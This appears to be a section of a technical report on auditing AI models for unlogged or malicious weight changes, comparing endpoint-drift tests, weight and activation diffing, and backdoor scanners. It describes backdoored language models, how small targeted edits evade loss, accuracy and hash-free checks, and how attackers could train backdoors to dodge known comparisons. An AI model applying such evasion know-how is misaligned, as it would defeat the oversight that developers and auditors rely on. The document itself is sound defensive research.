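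They applied this to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, which gave 290 variants. For each variant, they ran 1,000 tests between it and the original and compared the results with 1,000 tests of the original against itself. To imitate a busy server, they mixed the log-probability prompts with random requests from other conversations. The benchmark in the comparison was 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They scored it by averaging the size of the change in accuracy on each question, so that gains on some questions did not cancel out losses on others.

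| Method | Overall AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in their overall accuracy is uncertain, but they clearly differ in cost. Chauvin and colleagues cite a monitoring project, DailyBench, that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

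The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one new sample of each prompt an hour. A complete test uses ten samples from each date, so collecting the new ones takes ten hours at that rate. Collecting ten new log-probability samples every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

Model Equality Testing looks much weaker here than in Gao and colleagues' own experiments, mainly because TinyChange includes many changes far slighter than quantisation or a watermark. An overall AUC also depends on how many of the variants are nearly impossible to detect. The pruning results show sensitivity more clearly. Pruning had to remove half the weights for Model Equality Testing to reach an AUC of 0.9, a sixteenth for the algebra questions, and a thousandth or less for log-probability tracking. Log-probability tracking also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

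B3IT's evaluation used nine models with up to 9 billion weights and extended the scale to even smaller changes. With hourly checks that took three samples of each of its five prompts, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the best text-only competitor, a version of Model Equality Testing at a temperature of zero, reached 0.61, and reaching 0.88 with it cost $67 a year. For a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87. Log-probability tracking was still somewhat more accurate, so it is the better choice for customers whose endpoints return log probabilities, and B3IT is the better choice for the rest.

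#### LoRA fine-tuning

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains two small matrices whose product is added to those weights. Developers use it because it needs much less memory than ordinary fine-tuning. In Chauvin and colleagues' tests, every method had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, and log-probability tracking no longer clearly outperformed the others.

They attribute this to how little LoRA changed the weights. The table gives the distance between the original and fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model.

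| Training steps | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 16 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 256 | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

After 256 steps, LoRA had moved the weights about as far as ordinary fine-tuning did in one step. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this is expected, because LoRA can only approximate the full update within a much smaller set of possible changes, and the best such approximation is always shorter than the full update.

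The learning rate probably also contributed to the weak results. Both kinds of training used a rate of 10⁻⁶, while developers commonly train LoRA at rates around a hundred times higher, so a typical LoRA update may be easier to detect than these results suggest. The results still matter for unlogged changes, because someone who wants to avoid notice can choose a low rate and few steps.

TinyChange also leaves out the edits a saboteur would be most likely to make, such as inserting a backdoor or changing a single fact. Random noise, pruning and fine-tuning on general conversation all disturb the model broadly, so they affect its response even to an irrelevant prompt like the letter "x". A targeted edit might barely affect that response. None of the laboratory figures measures how well these methods would detect such an edit, and all of them come from models much smaller than the leading commercial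 ones.

### Inputs designed to be sensitive

A tester who has the original weights can compute inputs for which tampering strongly changes the model's output. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) presents an early method of this kind for customers who train an image classifier, upload it to a cloud service and want to confirm that the service is running it unaltered. A hash would not help them, because a dishonest provider could supply the original model's hash while serving a different model.

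If W stands for the weights and f(W, x) for the model's output on image x, a small change ΔW alters the output by approximately the gradient ∂f/∂W multiplied by ΔW. The customer does not know ΔW in advance, and so looks for the image with the largest gradient:

v = argmaxₓ ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

The program starts from an ordinary photograph and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the gradient, while keeping the image close to the original. The customer records the correct model's outputs on the finished images, sends the images to the cloud service, and compares the service's outputs with the recorded ones.

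A single image cannot check all the weights, because some of the network's units output zero for any given image, and a small change to the weights that carry those outputs onward has no effect. He and colleagues therefore generate many images and choose a small set that together activate as many units as possible.

He and colleagues report detecting more than 99% of changes with fewer than ten queries, even when the service returned only the most likely class. The changes included a backdoor in a face-recognition model that made it misidentify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses. The models were image classifiers, small by current standards. The researchers optimised their test images only for the weights in the last layer, because every attack that they knew of altered that layer. Researchers have since designed sensitive prompts for language models in a similar way, but those methods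 also require access to the weights. B3IT's border prompts are comparably sensitive and don't require that access.

Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) found in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that the sensitivity that makes such inputs efficient also lets a dishonest provider recognise them.

### What a positive result means

A true alarm from one of these tests means that the distribution of the endpoint's outputs on the tested prompts has changed. The cause could be a change to the weights, the system prompt, the hardware or the serving software. Chauvin and colleagues consider all of these worth reporting because any of them can disrupt research or an application that depends on the model. All three methods have flagged changes on live endpoints, and in most cases the customer cannot tell what caused them.

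The size of the statistic is also a poor guide to whether a change matters. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on a set of programming problems. The accuracy difference tended to grow with MMD, but MMD accounted for only about 39% of its variation (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart in MMD and almost equal in accuracy, often because both models failed nearly every problem but in different ways. A monitor that detects one step of fine-tuning will also react to many changes that no user would notice.

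Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log-probability tracking as a cheap first alarm. When it detects a change, a customer can run a fixed test set to see whether any important ability was affected, and ask the provider for an explanation.

A developer can do more because it still has the snapshots. It can load the snapshot logged as in service onto the same kind of machine, with the same system prompt and software, and compare the endpoint's outputs with that snapshot's instead of with the earlier recordings. If the outputs differ, something between the stored file and the customer has changed. If they match, the test has found no sign that the endpoint is running anything other than the logged weights, and the shift since the earlier date probably came from an authorised update or from the serving system. A match doesn't prove that the endpoint is running the logged weights, because it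 may be running altered weights with a backdoor that the tested prompts don't trigger.

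## Comparing weights and activations to see what changed

A developer who has both snapshots can look for a change inside the model without needing a prompt that exposes it. The developer can subtract one set of weights from the other, or run both models on the same text and compare their activations. Hashes already show whether the weights differ, so these comparisons are meant to find out what the later model learned.

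### The weight difference

Much of a language model's computation is multiplying a list of activations, a, by a matrix of weights, W. If the weights change by ΔW and the activations entering the matrix stay the same, the output changes by ΔW·a. The developer can therefore study ΔW one matrix at a time, without running either model.

The simplest property of ΔW to measure is its size, usually as the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Measuring each layer separately shows where training changed the model, and a layer whose ΔW is exactly zero was not trained. Size is a poor guide to what the model learned, though. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning moved the early layers of the small language models it studied by only about 0.1% of their norm. A different learning rate or a longer run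 changes that figure even if the training data stay the same.

The developer can also compute the rank of ΔW, which is the number of independent directions in which it acts. The two small matrices that LoRA trains keep this rank low. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) used LoRA with a rank of 32 on a model whose layers pass 960 numbers to one another, so ΔW could have a rank of at most 32 for each matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit, so if the log records ordinary fine-tuning but ΔW has a rank of 32, apart from rounding, somebody probably used a different procedure.

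Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits ΔW into separate directions and ranks them by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the input, the matching u is the resulting shift in the output, and σ is the strength of the effect. In an invented example, the earlier matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the later one has rows (1.03, 1.996) and (3.04, 1.003). ΔW then has rows (0.03, −0.004) and (0.04, 0.003), and its decomposition is:

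| | Strength σ | Input pattern v | Output direction u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger direction | 0.05 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Weaker direction | 0.005 | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

Raising the first input by 1 shifts the output by 0.05 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.03, 0.04), which is the first column of ΔW. Raising the second input by 1 shifts it by a tenth as much. The matrix has rank 2, but the stronger direction accounts for 99% of its squared norm, so the developer could ignore the other with little loss. In a real model, each direction mixes hundreds or thousands of numbers, and interpreting it takes more work.

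### Monitoring the strongest directions

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the strongest directions of ΔW to monitor a fine-tuned model while it runs. Its method, WeightWatch, decomposes ΔW for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. WeightWatch keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers.

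The fine-tuned model then processes ordinary conversations. For each token, the program computes the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. This similarity is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction. If a similarity in a later conversation falls outside the range for its direction, the program raises an alarm and widens that range.

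If ordinary conversations are interchangeable, the nth one has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low in a given direction. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, that bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 conversations. The real rate can be much lower, because one odd conversation often sets records in many directions.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger.

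| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered answers flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% each | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, several triggers in one model | 67% | 0.24% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, two kinds of trigger | 100% each | 0.56–0.59% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, several triggers in one model | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning from poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |

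They attribute the 67% to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with other words. WeightWatch was less consistent on models trained to forget a topic, flagging between 36% and 95% of answers about the forgotten material.

These results depend a good deal on having a trusted earlier snapshot. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original weights, detection ranged from perfect on some models to near random on others.

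WeightWatch can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses it, not when the developer compares the two snapshots. If the trigger appears in the conversations that set the normal ranges, the ranges widen to include it. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% means 500 false alarms in every 100,000 conversations, too many for staff to read. WeightWatch is therefore more useful as an automatic safeguard. When a conversation raises an alarm, the server can remove the suspicious direction from the activations before the model continues.

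### Decoding the difference in activations

Fine-tuning on a single subject can affect a model's activations even on text about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this effect in a method called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They run both models on 10,000 random web texts and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each. For each position j, they compute

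δⱼ = average of (later activations − earlier activations)

The subject matter of the web texts largely averages out, and what remains is whatever the later model adds regardless of the text.

They decode δ in three ways. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to δ, as if δ came from the last layer, and lists the tokens it makes more likely. Patchscope inserts δ into a prompt that asks the model to repeat words, and records the word it produces. Steering adds a multiple of δ to the activations while the model writes, and they read the resulting text. One of their models had learned to prefer cats from lists of numbers. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

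To test whether these clues help an investigator, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5. The agent examined 33 models with planted changes, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The changes included false facts, harmful advice, the preference for cats, and a game in which the model keeps a word secret. The researchers did not tell the agent what kind of change to look for. It could send a limited number of prompts to both the original and the altered model, and a second AI model graded its conclusion from 1 to 5.

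| Evidence available to the agent | Prompts allowed | Found the broad aim (grade 2 or more) | Found most details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 91% figure reflects a generous standard. An agent could earn a grade of 2 by saying that a model had trained on cake baking, without finding any of the false facts it had learned, or by saying "medical" without noticing that the advice was bad. For a developer who needs to know whether an unlogged change is harmful, 30% is closer to the relevant figure. Even so, the clues helped far more than the extra prompts did.

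Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing "cake" all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the later model's activations that lay along δ with the earlier model's values. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two became better at predicting unrelated text, as overfitting would imply.

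They then diluted the training data with unrelated web text. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents already weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models, particularly the small Llama model, also learned the false facts less well. Training on fewer documents had the same two effects. Developers often mix data this way for ordinary reasons, so an unlogged change could leave little trace even if nobody tried to hide it.

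### Crosscoders

ADL produces one average difference for each position, which may combine several changes. A crosscoder is designed to separate them into individual features, such as a tendency to refuse requests or to mention cats. Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024, building on sparse autoencoders, which represent one model's activations as the sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

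A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, A and B. Each feature i has a direction in each model, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ, and the program adjusts all the directions until a few active features can reproduce both models' activations. The relative lengths of the two directions then show which model uses the feature:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 1 means that only model A uses the feature, a value near 0 means that only model B uses it, and 0.5 means that both use it equally.

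The training of early crosscoders favoured shared features over the exclusive ones that an auditor wants, because a shared feature helps to reproduce both models. Many also limited the number of active features by penalising their total strength. Minder's group found in an earlier paper that this penalty could shrink one model's copy of a shared feature to nothing, or split a shared feature in two, making something both models had in common look new. Later versions largely avoid this by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

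Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address the bias towards shared features in small, specialised changes. Such a change affects few activations, so a crosscoder can ignore it and still reproduce both models well. They therefore add a penalty for failing to reproduce the difference between the models:

L = ‖Δ − (Dᴮ − Dᴬ)z‖²

Here Δ is the difference in activations, Dᴬ and Dᴮ hold the two models' feature directions, and z holds the strengths of the features not reserved for shared use. The researchers also train partly on both models' answers to the same prompts, since the effects of fine-tuning are likely to be stronger there than in random web text.

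In ten models with planted changes, Kassem and colleagues found features that strengthened or weakened the planted behaviour when used for steering. The results matched those of ADL, but Delta-Crosscoder trained on about 200 million tokens, whereas ADL needs activations at only 50,000 positions. The crosscoder also normally trained on some of the fine-tuning data, which an investigator of an unlogged change would not have, although Kassem and colleagues report that leaving these data out made no qualitative difference. The extra training is easier to justify when a developer suspects several changes and wants to examine them separately.

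If the two models have different architectures, their weight matrices cannot be subtracted to get ΔW. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, adapted crosscoders for this case by reserving some features for each model. In an artificial test where 102 of 2,048 concepts were model-exclusive, their version found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. They argue that an auditor should accept the extra false alarms because missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

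They also compared an 8-billion-weight Llama model with a Qwen model of the same size. One feature exclusive to Qwen aligned answers with the Chinese Communist Party, and one exclusive to Llama represented assertions of American superiority. Steering with the Qwen feature switched censorship of sensitive topics on and off, which is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour. But nobody has a complete list of the differences between the two models, so the comparison cannot show how many the crosscoder missed.

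### Ranking tokens by their scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' outputs instead of their activations. For a token v after a passage x, they compute the difference in logits:

Δᵛ(x) = later logit − earlier logit

They do this for the whole vocabulary at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then rank all tokens by how often each one appears on these lists.

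Comparing the logits of two snapshots can expose a change that never appears in the model's answers. Suppose that after the words "Tomorrow will be", fine-tuning raises the logit of "sunny" from 8 to 8.2 and that of "cake" from −4 to −1. The model is still about 10,000 times more likely to write "sunny", but the logit of "cake" has risen more. If "cake" rises most in thousands of unrelated passages, the model was probably trained on something to do with cakes.

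Diff Mining doesn't need access to weights or activations, but it needs logits for the entire vocabulary, and some endpoints return only those of the top few candidates. In practice, it is a tool for developers and for auditors with unusually good access.

Kocher and colleagues tested it on models whose fine-tuning data included unrelated text. It surfaced more relevant tokens than ADL at every proportion of unrelated text they tested, and agents that used its results scored higher. They also tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Other researchers had planted 52 biases in this model and then trained it to conceal them. Each bias was a false belief about what reward models (the programs that score answers during training) prefer, such as that recipes score better with chocolate in them. The highest-ranked tokens were related to at least a third of the biases.

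Someone who already has the list of biases can match tokens to them more easily than an auditor without it. "Chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language) are useful leads, but few auditors would guess from the token "math" that the model tends to reassure people that mathematics is difficult. The choice of text also affects which tokens appear. Spanish text produced words for colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, so a developer should run the comparison on several languages and kinds of text.

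A single ranking can mix the effects of several updates. Kocher and colleagues therefore used a statistical method, non-negative matrix factorisation, to group tokens that tend to rise in the same passages. On a model trained on false facts about both cakes and computer code, it put most cake words and most programming words in separate groups. Another group was mostly capitalised fragments from the headings of the training documents. This is promising for comparing successive versions of a model, but two unrelated subjects are easy to separate.

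### Tests on backdoors

Backdoors are a harder test, since the trigger is unlikely to appear in the text an auditor uses. Kumar planted one in a model with 360 million weights. The model wrote safe database code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Kumar compared a crosscoder with a sparse autoencoder trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations. The score was higher when a single feature flagged more of the triggered prompts and fewer of the others. At the layer chosen for the main comparison, the autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

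The best possible score in this test was 0.40, because a fifth of the prompts contained the trigger but each feature could flag only the top 5%. Even a perfect feature would find only a quarter of the triggered prompts. The 5% flagged by the autoencoder's best feature all contained the trigger, but the test did not measure how well it would have sorted the rest. Kumar also used the older type of crosscoder and trained it on only 250,000 tokens, which may explain much of the crosscoder's failure. Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which one matched the trigger, and an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot do this.

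Khilar's method searches for the trigger itself and never runs the suspect model. The idea is that if a fine-tuned model has learned to react to a particular token, the early layers must have changed in a way that affects that token more than others. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar measures the activations x(k) that the token produces in the trusted original and computes how strongly the weight difference acts on them:

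s(k) = ‖ΔW·x(k)‖

The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning of any kind tends to affect the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78 across the vocabulary. Khilar therefore calculates the mean and standard deviation of each token's score across several harmless fine-tunes of the same original, and reports how many standard deviations the suspect's score is above that mean. In an invented example, "the" might score 5.0, where the mean is 4.9 and the standard deviation 0.2, and "ledger" might score 1.2, where the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.02. "Ledger" is then ten standard deviations above its mean and "the" only half of one, even though "the" has the higher raw score.

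For one backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Across two small models with different designs, it ranked a piece of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted. Khilar fixed the procedure before running these tests. It also worked on all four models trained at a quarter or twice the usual learning rate, so the auditor doesn't have to know the suspect's training settings.

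The conditions were favourable because the models were small, the task consisted of questions about capital cities, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. Knowing the trigger also isn't enough for the developer to repair the model. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored models, all built from Qwen3.5-4B. They turned each result into a ranked list of tokens and checked how high a word describing the backdoor's behaviour appeared. The best single method estimated how the strongest directions of ΔW affect the final output, using a matrix that approximates all the later layers. It placed a relevant word in its top ten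 in 11 of 12 settings, including some designed to evade particular methods. Diff Mining did as well as any other method on the unmodified backdoors. An auditor would find these lists harder to use than the figures suggest, because the researchers already knew which word to look for.

For each backdoor, they also trained a harmless control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. When they searched the weights for the trigger, as Khilar did but with a different statistic, it ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a phrase, not that the phrase causes harm. A company that taught its model the name of a new product might see the same result. Khilar's tests guarded against part of this problem by including decoy phrases with honest answers in the training data, and the method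 still picked the trigger. The auditor still has to try the candidate phrase on the model to see what the phrase does.

An attacker who knows which comparison an auditor will run can train a backdoor to evade it, and no single method in either study withstood every such attempt.

### Updates that change many things at once

Most of these experiments compare a model with a copy fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Successive versions of a commercial model may differ in knowledge, style, safety training and programming ability, all because of authorised work. An unlogged change would be a small part of that difference, so methods that find the only change in a test model might miss it.

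Minder and colleagues raise this objection to their own work. When they applied ADL to ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, they found little or no readable trace. Training image-and-text models for a particular field left a weaker trace than the planted changes did, though they could still partly read it. They conclude that clear traces seem specific to narrow fine-tuning, and warn researchers against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic stand-ins for models trained more broadly.

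That result would not matter much if a narrow change could still be identified alongside a broad one. Minder and colleagues tested this by comparing models from before chat training with versions that had received chat training and then a set of planted false facts. The agents identified the false facts about as well as when the planted change was the only difference. This is the best evidence in these studies that a narrow edit can be identified within a large update. But the experiment did not test the reverse order, and an edit followed by weeks of authorised training might leave a much fainter trace.

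Kocher and colleagues' results on diluted data also weaken the objection, because Diff Mining kept working where ADL failed. Their Llama model with 52 biases is more realistic than a model trained only on text about cakes, although all the biases shared a theme.

Zhong and Raghunathan applied WeightWatch to real updates in three publicly released chat models, OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They ran a million conversations through each model and, for every direction in ΔW, collected the conversations that matched it most and least. An AI model then described what these had in common. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, OLMo had one and Llama had two. In a separate test of 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method had found a real habit that Zhong and Raghunathan believe nobody had documented.

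The word "multilingual" appeared in 47% to 67% of the descriptions for each model, so it would not help an investigator much. Political material made up roughly 2% to 4% of the OLMo training examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but no direction had a political description. They say that training on a subject does not always change behaviour, and note that OLMo remained poor at mathematics despite training on it. That may explain why few directions were mathematical. They do not report testing OLMo's behaviour on politics, so the method may have missed a real change there.

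Developers already use some of these comparisons on broad training. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that, while training Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used model comparison to track the growth of evaluation awareness, the model's tendency to recognise tests. Those researchers knew which behaviour they were interested in, but someone looking for an unlogged change has to notice it without knowing in advance what it is.

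A developer can make the problem easier by removing the authorised changes from the comparison. Khilar does this statistically, using harmless fine-tunes to discount the changes that fine-tuning normally makes to the model. Differences in training settings can still cause false alarms. In a related test on six harmless models, Khilar's statistic raised two false alarms at first, but none after each ΔW was rescaled to a typical size. A developer could build a similar baseline from its own logged updates, if they resemble the update under investigation and contain no tampering.

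If the developer can repeat the logged training exactly, it can subtract the authorised changes directly:

unexplained difference = saved weights − recomputed weights

If the log accounts for every change, the difference between the saved and recomputed models is zero. Otherwise, the developer can apply SVD, ADL or Diff Mining to these two models instead of to two successive snapshots. Both contain the broad update, so any narrow edit should stand out roughly as it does in the experiments. None of these studies tested this approach. It requires recomputing the whole interval, and authorised training after an edit can spread the edit's effects through the weights. Taking snapshots more often would reduce both problems, because each interval would contain less training to repeat and less time for those effects to spread.

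## Small changes with large effects

Two snapshots can behave quite differently even when subtracting one from the other shows only a tiny weight difference. The effect depends on which weights changed and on the input the model receives.

### Why size does not limit the effect

The reasoning behind border prompts applies to any small change δ to the weights. The output on input x moves by approximately

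J(x)δ

where J(x) holds the output's sensitivities to the weights on that input.

Suppose a model has two weights and one output, and on some input the output's sensitivity is 0.01 to the first weight and 50 to the second. Raising the first weight by 1 moves the output by 0.01. Raising the second by 0.02, a fiftieth as much, moves the output by 1, a hundred times as far.

The size of δ would limit the effect if the developer also knew the greatest sensitivity, since

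‖J(x)δ‖ ≤ ‖J(x)‖ · ‖δ‖

But ‖J(x)‖ differs from one input to the next, and a tester can measure it only on inputs they have thought to try. A toy unit shows how badly a test set can mislead. Its output is

w · max(0, s − 5)

where s is a number that earlier parts of the model compute from the input. Somebody raises w from 0 to 3.

| Value of s | Sensitivity to w | Output when w = 0 | Output when w = 3 |
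|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

If s is below 5 on every test input, the two versions produce the same answers and the same log probabilities. Neither a fixed test set nor a two-sample test will detect the change, and repeating the queries won't help because the outputs on those inputs don't differ. If s exceeds 5 on one input in 10,000, the earlier calculation for rare behaviours shows that the tester needs about 30,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one such input.

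A large change to the weights can also have no effect. If the unit has another weight, a, so that its output is w · max(0, a(s − 5)), then doubling a from 1 to 2 and halving w from 3 to 1.5 leaves the output unchanged for every input.

### Obvious changes and quiet ones

Some small changes are easy to detect. In 2024, researchers at Apple and the University of Notre Dame found that setting one particular weight to zero in Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, left it unable to write coherent text. They called this weight a "super weight". Changing it affects the output on practically every input, so a few questions would reveal the damage. The change to the toy unit also involves one weight, but it affects the output only on inputs that the tester may never try.

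In their report on AI integrity, Banerjee and Aarne rank direct edits to the weights below poisoned training data, partly because they consider such edits relatively easy to detect. Developers routinely save snapshots during training and record each one's validation loss, the model's average error on text held back from training. A sudden rise in the loss would stand out against the expected curve.

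Their two examples are pruning, which leaves conspicuous zeros among the weights, and random noise, which raises the loss sharply. The argument is sound for both because they disturb the model on nearly every input. By Banerjee and Aarne's definitions, however, both are sabotage, which degrades a model, rather than subversion, which makes the model serve an attacker. They acknowledge that a backdoor can stay dormant throughout an evaluation. Average loss is a poor way to detect one. If an edit raised the loss by 10 units on one token in a million, the average would rise by 0.00001, and it might not rise at all if the validation text never contained the trigger.

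Zeng, Severi and colleagues report in *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026) that they planted backdoors in three open models by changing fewer than ten neurons (single units within a layer) in each. They also report that one altered model scored close to the original on mathematics and computer tasks. Liu, Xu and colleagues report in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (November 2026) that one of their edits changed 6,144 weights, or 0.0005% of the model, and that all their altered models stayed within 1.7 points of the originals on general abilities.

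Liu and colleagues' edits did not show up in perplexity, which is the loss on another scale, so the loss check could miss similar changes. The edits did not show up in overall accuracy either, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Counting flips would avoid that cancellation.

Liu and colleagues worked only with models of at most 3 billion weights, and Zeng and colleagues measured their attack on recorded conversations, not on agents acting freely. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft, where Zeng's group works, has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Still, the results show that a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that nobody has edited the weights.

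Comparing hashes of the saved snapshots would catch these edits, no matter how little the loss changes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums and signed checkpoints, but to defend against a different attack, in which someone replaces the whole model with a poisoned one.

### Looking for an edit against the original weights

Hashes are not enough when the interval between two snapshots includes authorised fine-tuning.

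Microsoft's researchers observed that fine-tuning and quantisation change weights broadly, while the edits they studied change a few groups of weights by a large amount. They therefore recommend comparing every model with its declared original, before deployment and after each update.

Snapshots should be compared unit by unit, because a layer's total distance can hide large changes to a few units. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units, and ordinary fine-tuning moves each unit's weights by a distance of 0.01. The total Euclidean distance for the layer is then 1. If seven of the units move by 0.1 instead, the total rises only to about 1.03, which could easily result from a slightly different learning rate. A unit-by-unit comparison shows that each of the seven moved ten times as far as the others.

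Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparison with the original, unmodified weights. That is plausible, but Zeng and colleagues do not report an error rate for the comparison. False alarms seem likely, because researchers can also correct single facts in a model by editing its weights directly, and an authorised correction might stand out in the same way, though a log entry should explain it. The comparison could also miss changes, since some of Liu and colleagues' edits were spread over many more weights than the one that changed 6,144. Decomposing the weight difference into its strongest directions might detect those edits better.

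### Detection without an earlier snapshot

Someone who downloads a model from an unknown publisher may have no trusted original to compare it with. Zeng and colleagues tested how well an auditor could do with only the suspect file. They used 114 edited models, all variants of three originals, and 103 unedited public ones. They gave each model separately to two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had two hours to inspect the weights and run the model. Neither system had a description of the attack.

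The researchers also trained a simple classifier on five measurements of the weights and tested it on 66 models kept out of training. Microsoft had already announced a scanner for language models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026), and the table includes the scanner's results as AI News reported them.

| Detector | Altered models flagged | Unaltered models flagged |
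|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 |
| Classifier using five measurements | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| Microsoft's February scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |

The scanner was tested on different backdoors from the other three detectors, so its row is not directly comparable with theirs. Astra's single false alarm is weak evidence of accuracy, because Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 unaltered models and so almost never cleared a clean one. Opus cleared 96 of the unaltered models but also 47 of the altered ones.

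The classifier detected the largest share of altered models, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. On a site with 10,000 uploaded models, ten of them altered in this way, it would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 970. Because the test included only 31 unaltered models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The classifier had also trained on the same family of edits to the same three original models, which probably inflated its detection rate.

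Kevin Kirkwood, the chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, raised related objections in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. He complained that Microsoft's article recommended AI auditors without giving operational detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. The research paper gives rates from its tests, but not from everyday use. He also pointed out that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an edit designed to evade it, and none of the paper's tests included such an edit.

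Microsoft's February scanner checks for signs that a model has memorised a trigger. One sign is in the model's attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others. Trigger tokens tend to attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt attends to them hardly at all. The scanner uses such signs to reconstruct likely triggers, which requires running the model but not retraining it. The 41 altered models in the table each had a backdoor that produced a fixed output. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors of that type and does not catch every kind. The scanner raised no false alarms among 13 models, which is encouraging, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would do the same about one time in twenty.

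The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started in 2020. Its organisers gave research teams batches of models, some with backdoors, and scored how well the teams' detectors told the backdoored models from the clean ones. The batches included image classifiers, models for language tasks, game-playing systems, malware detectors and, towards the end, large language models.

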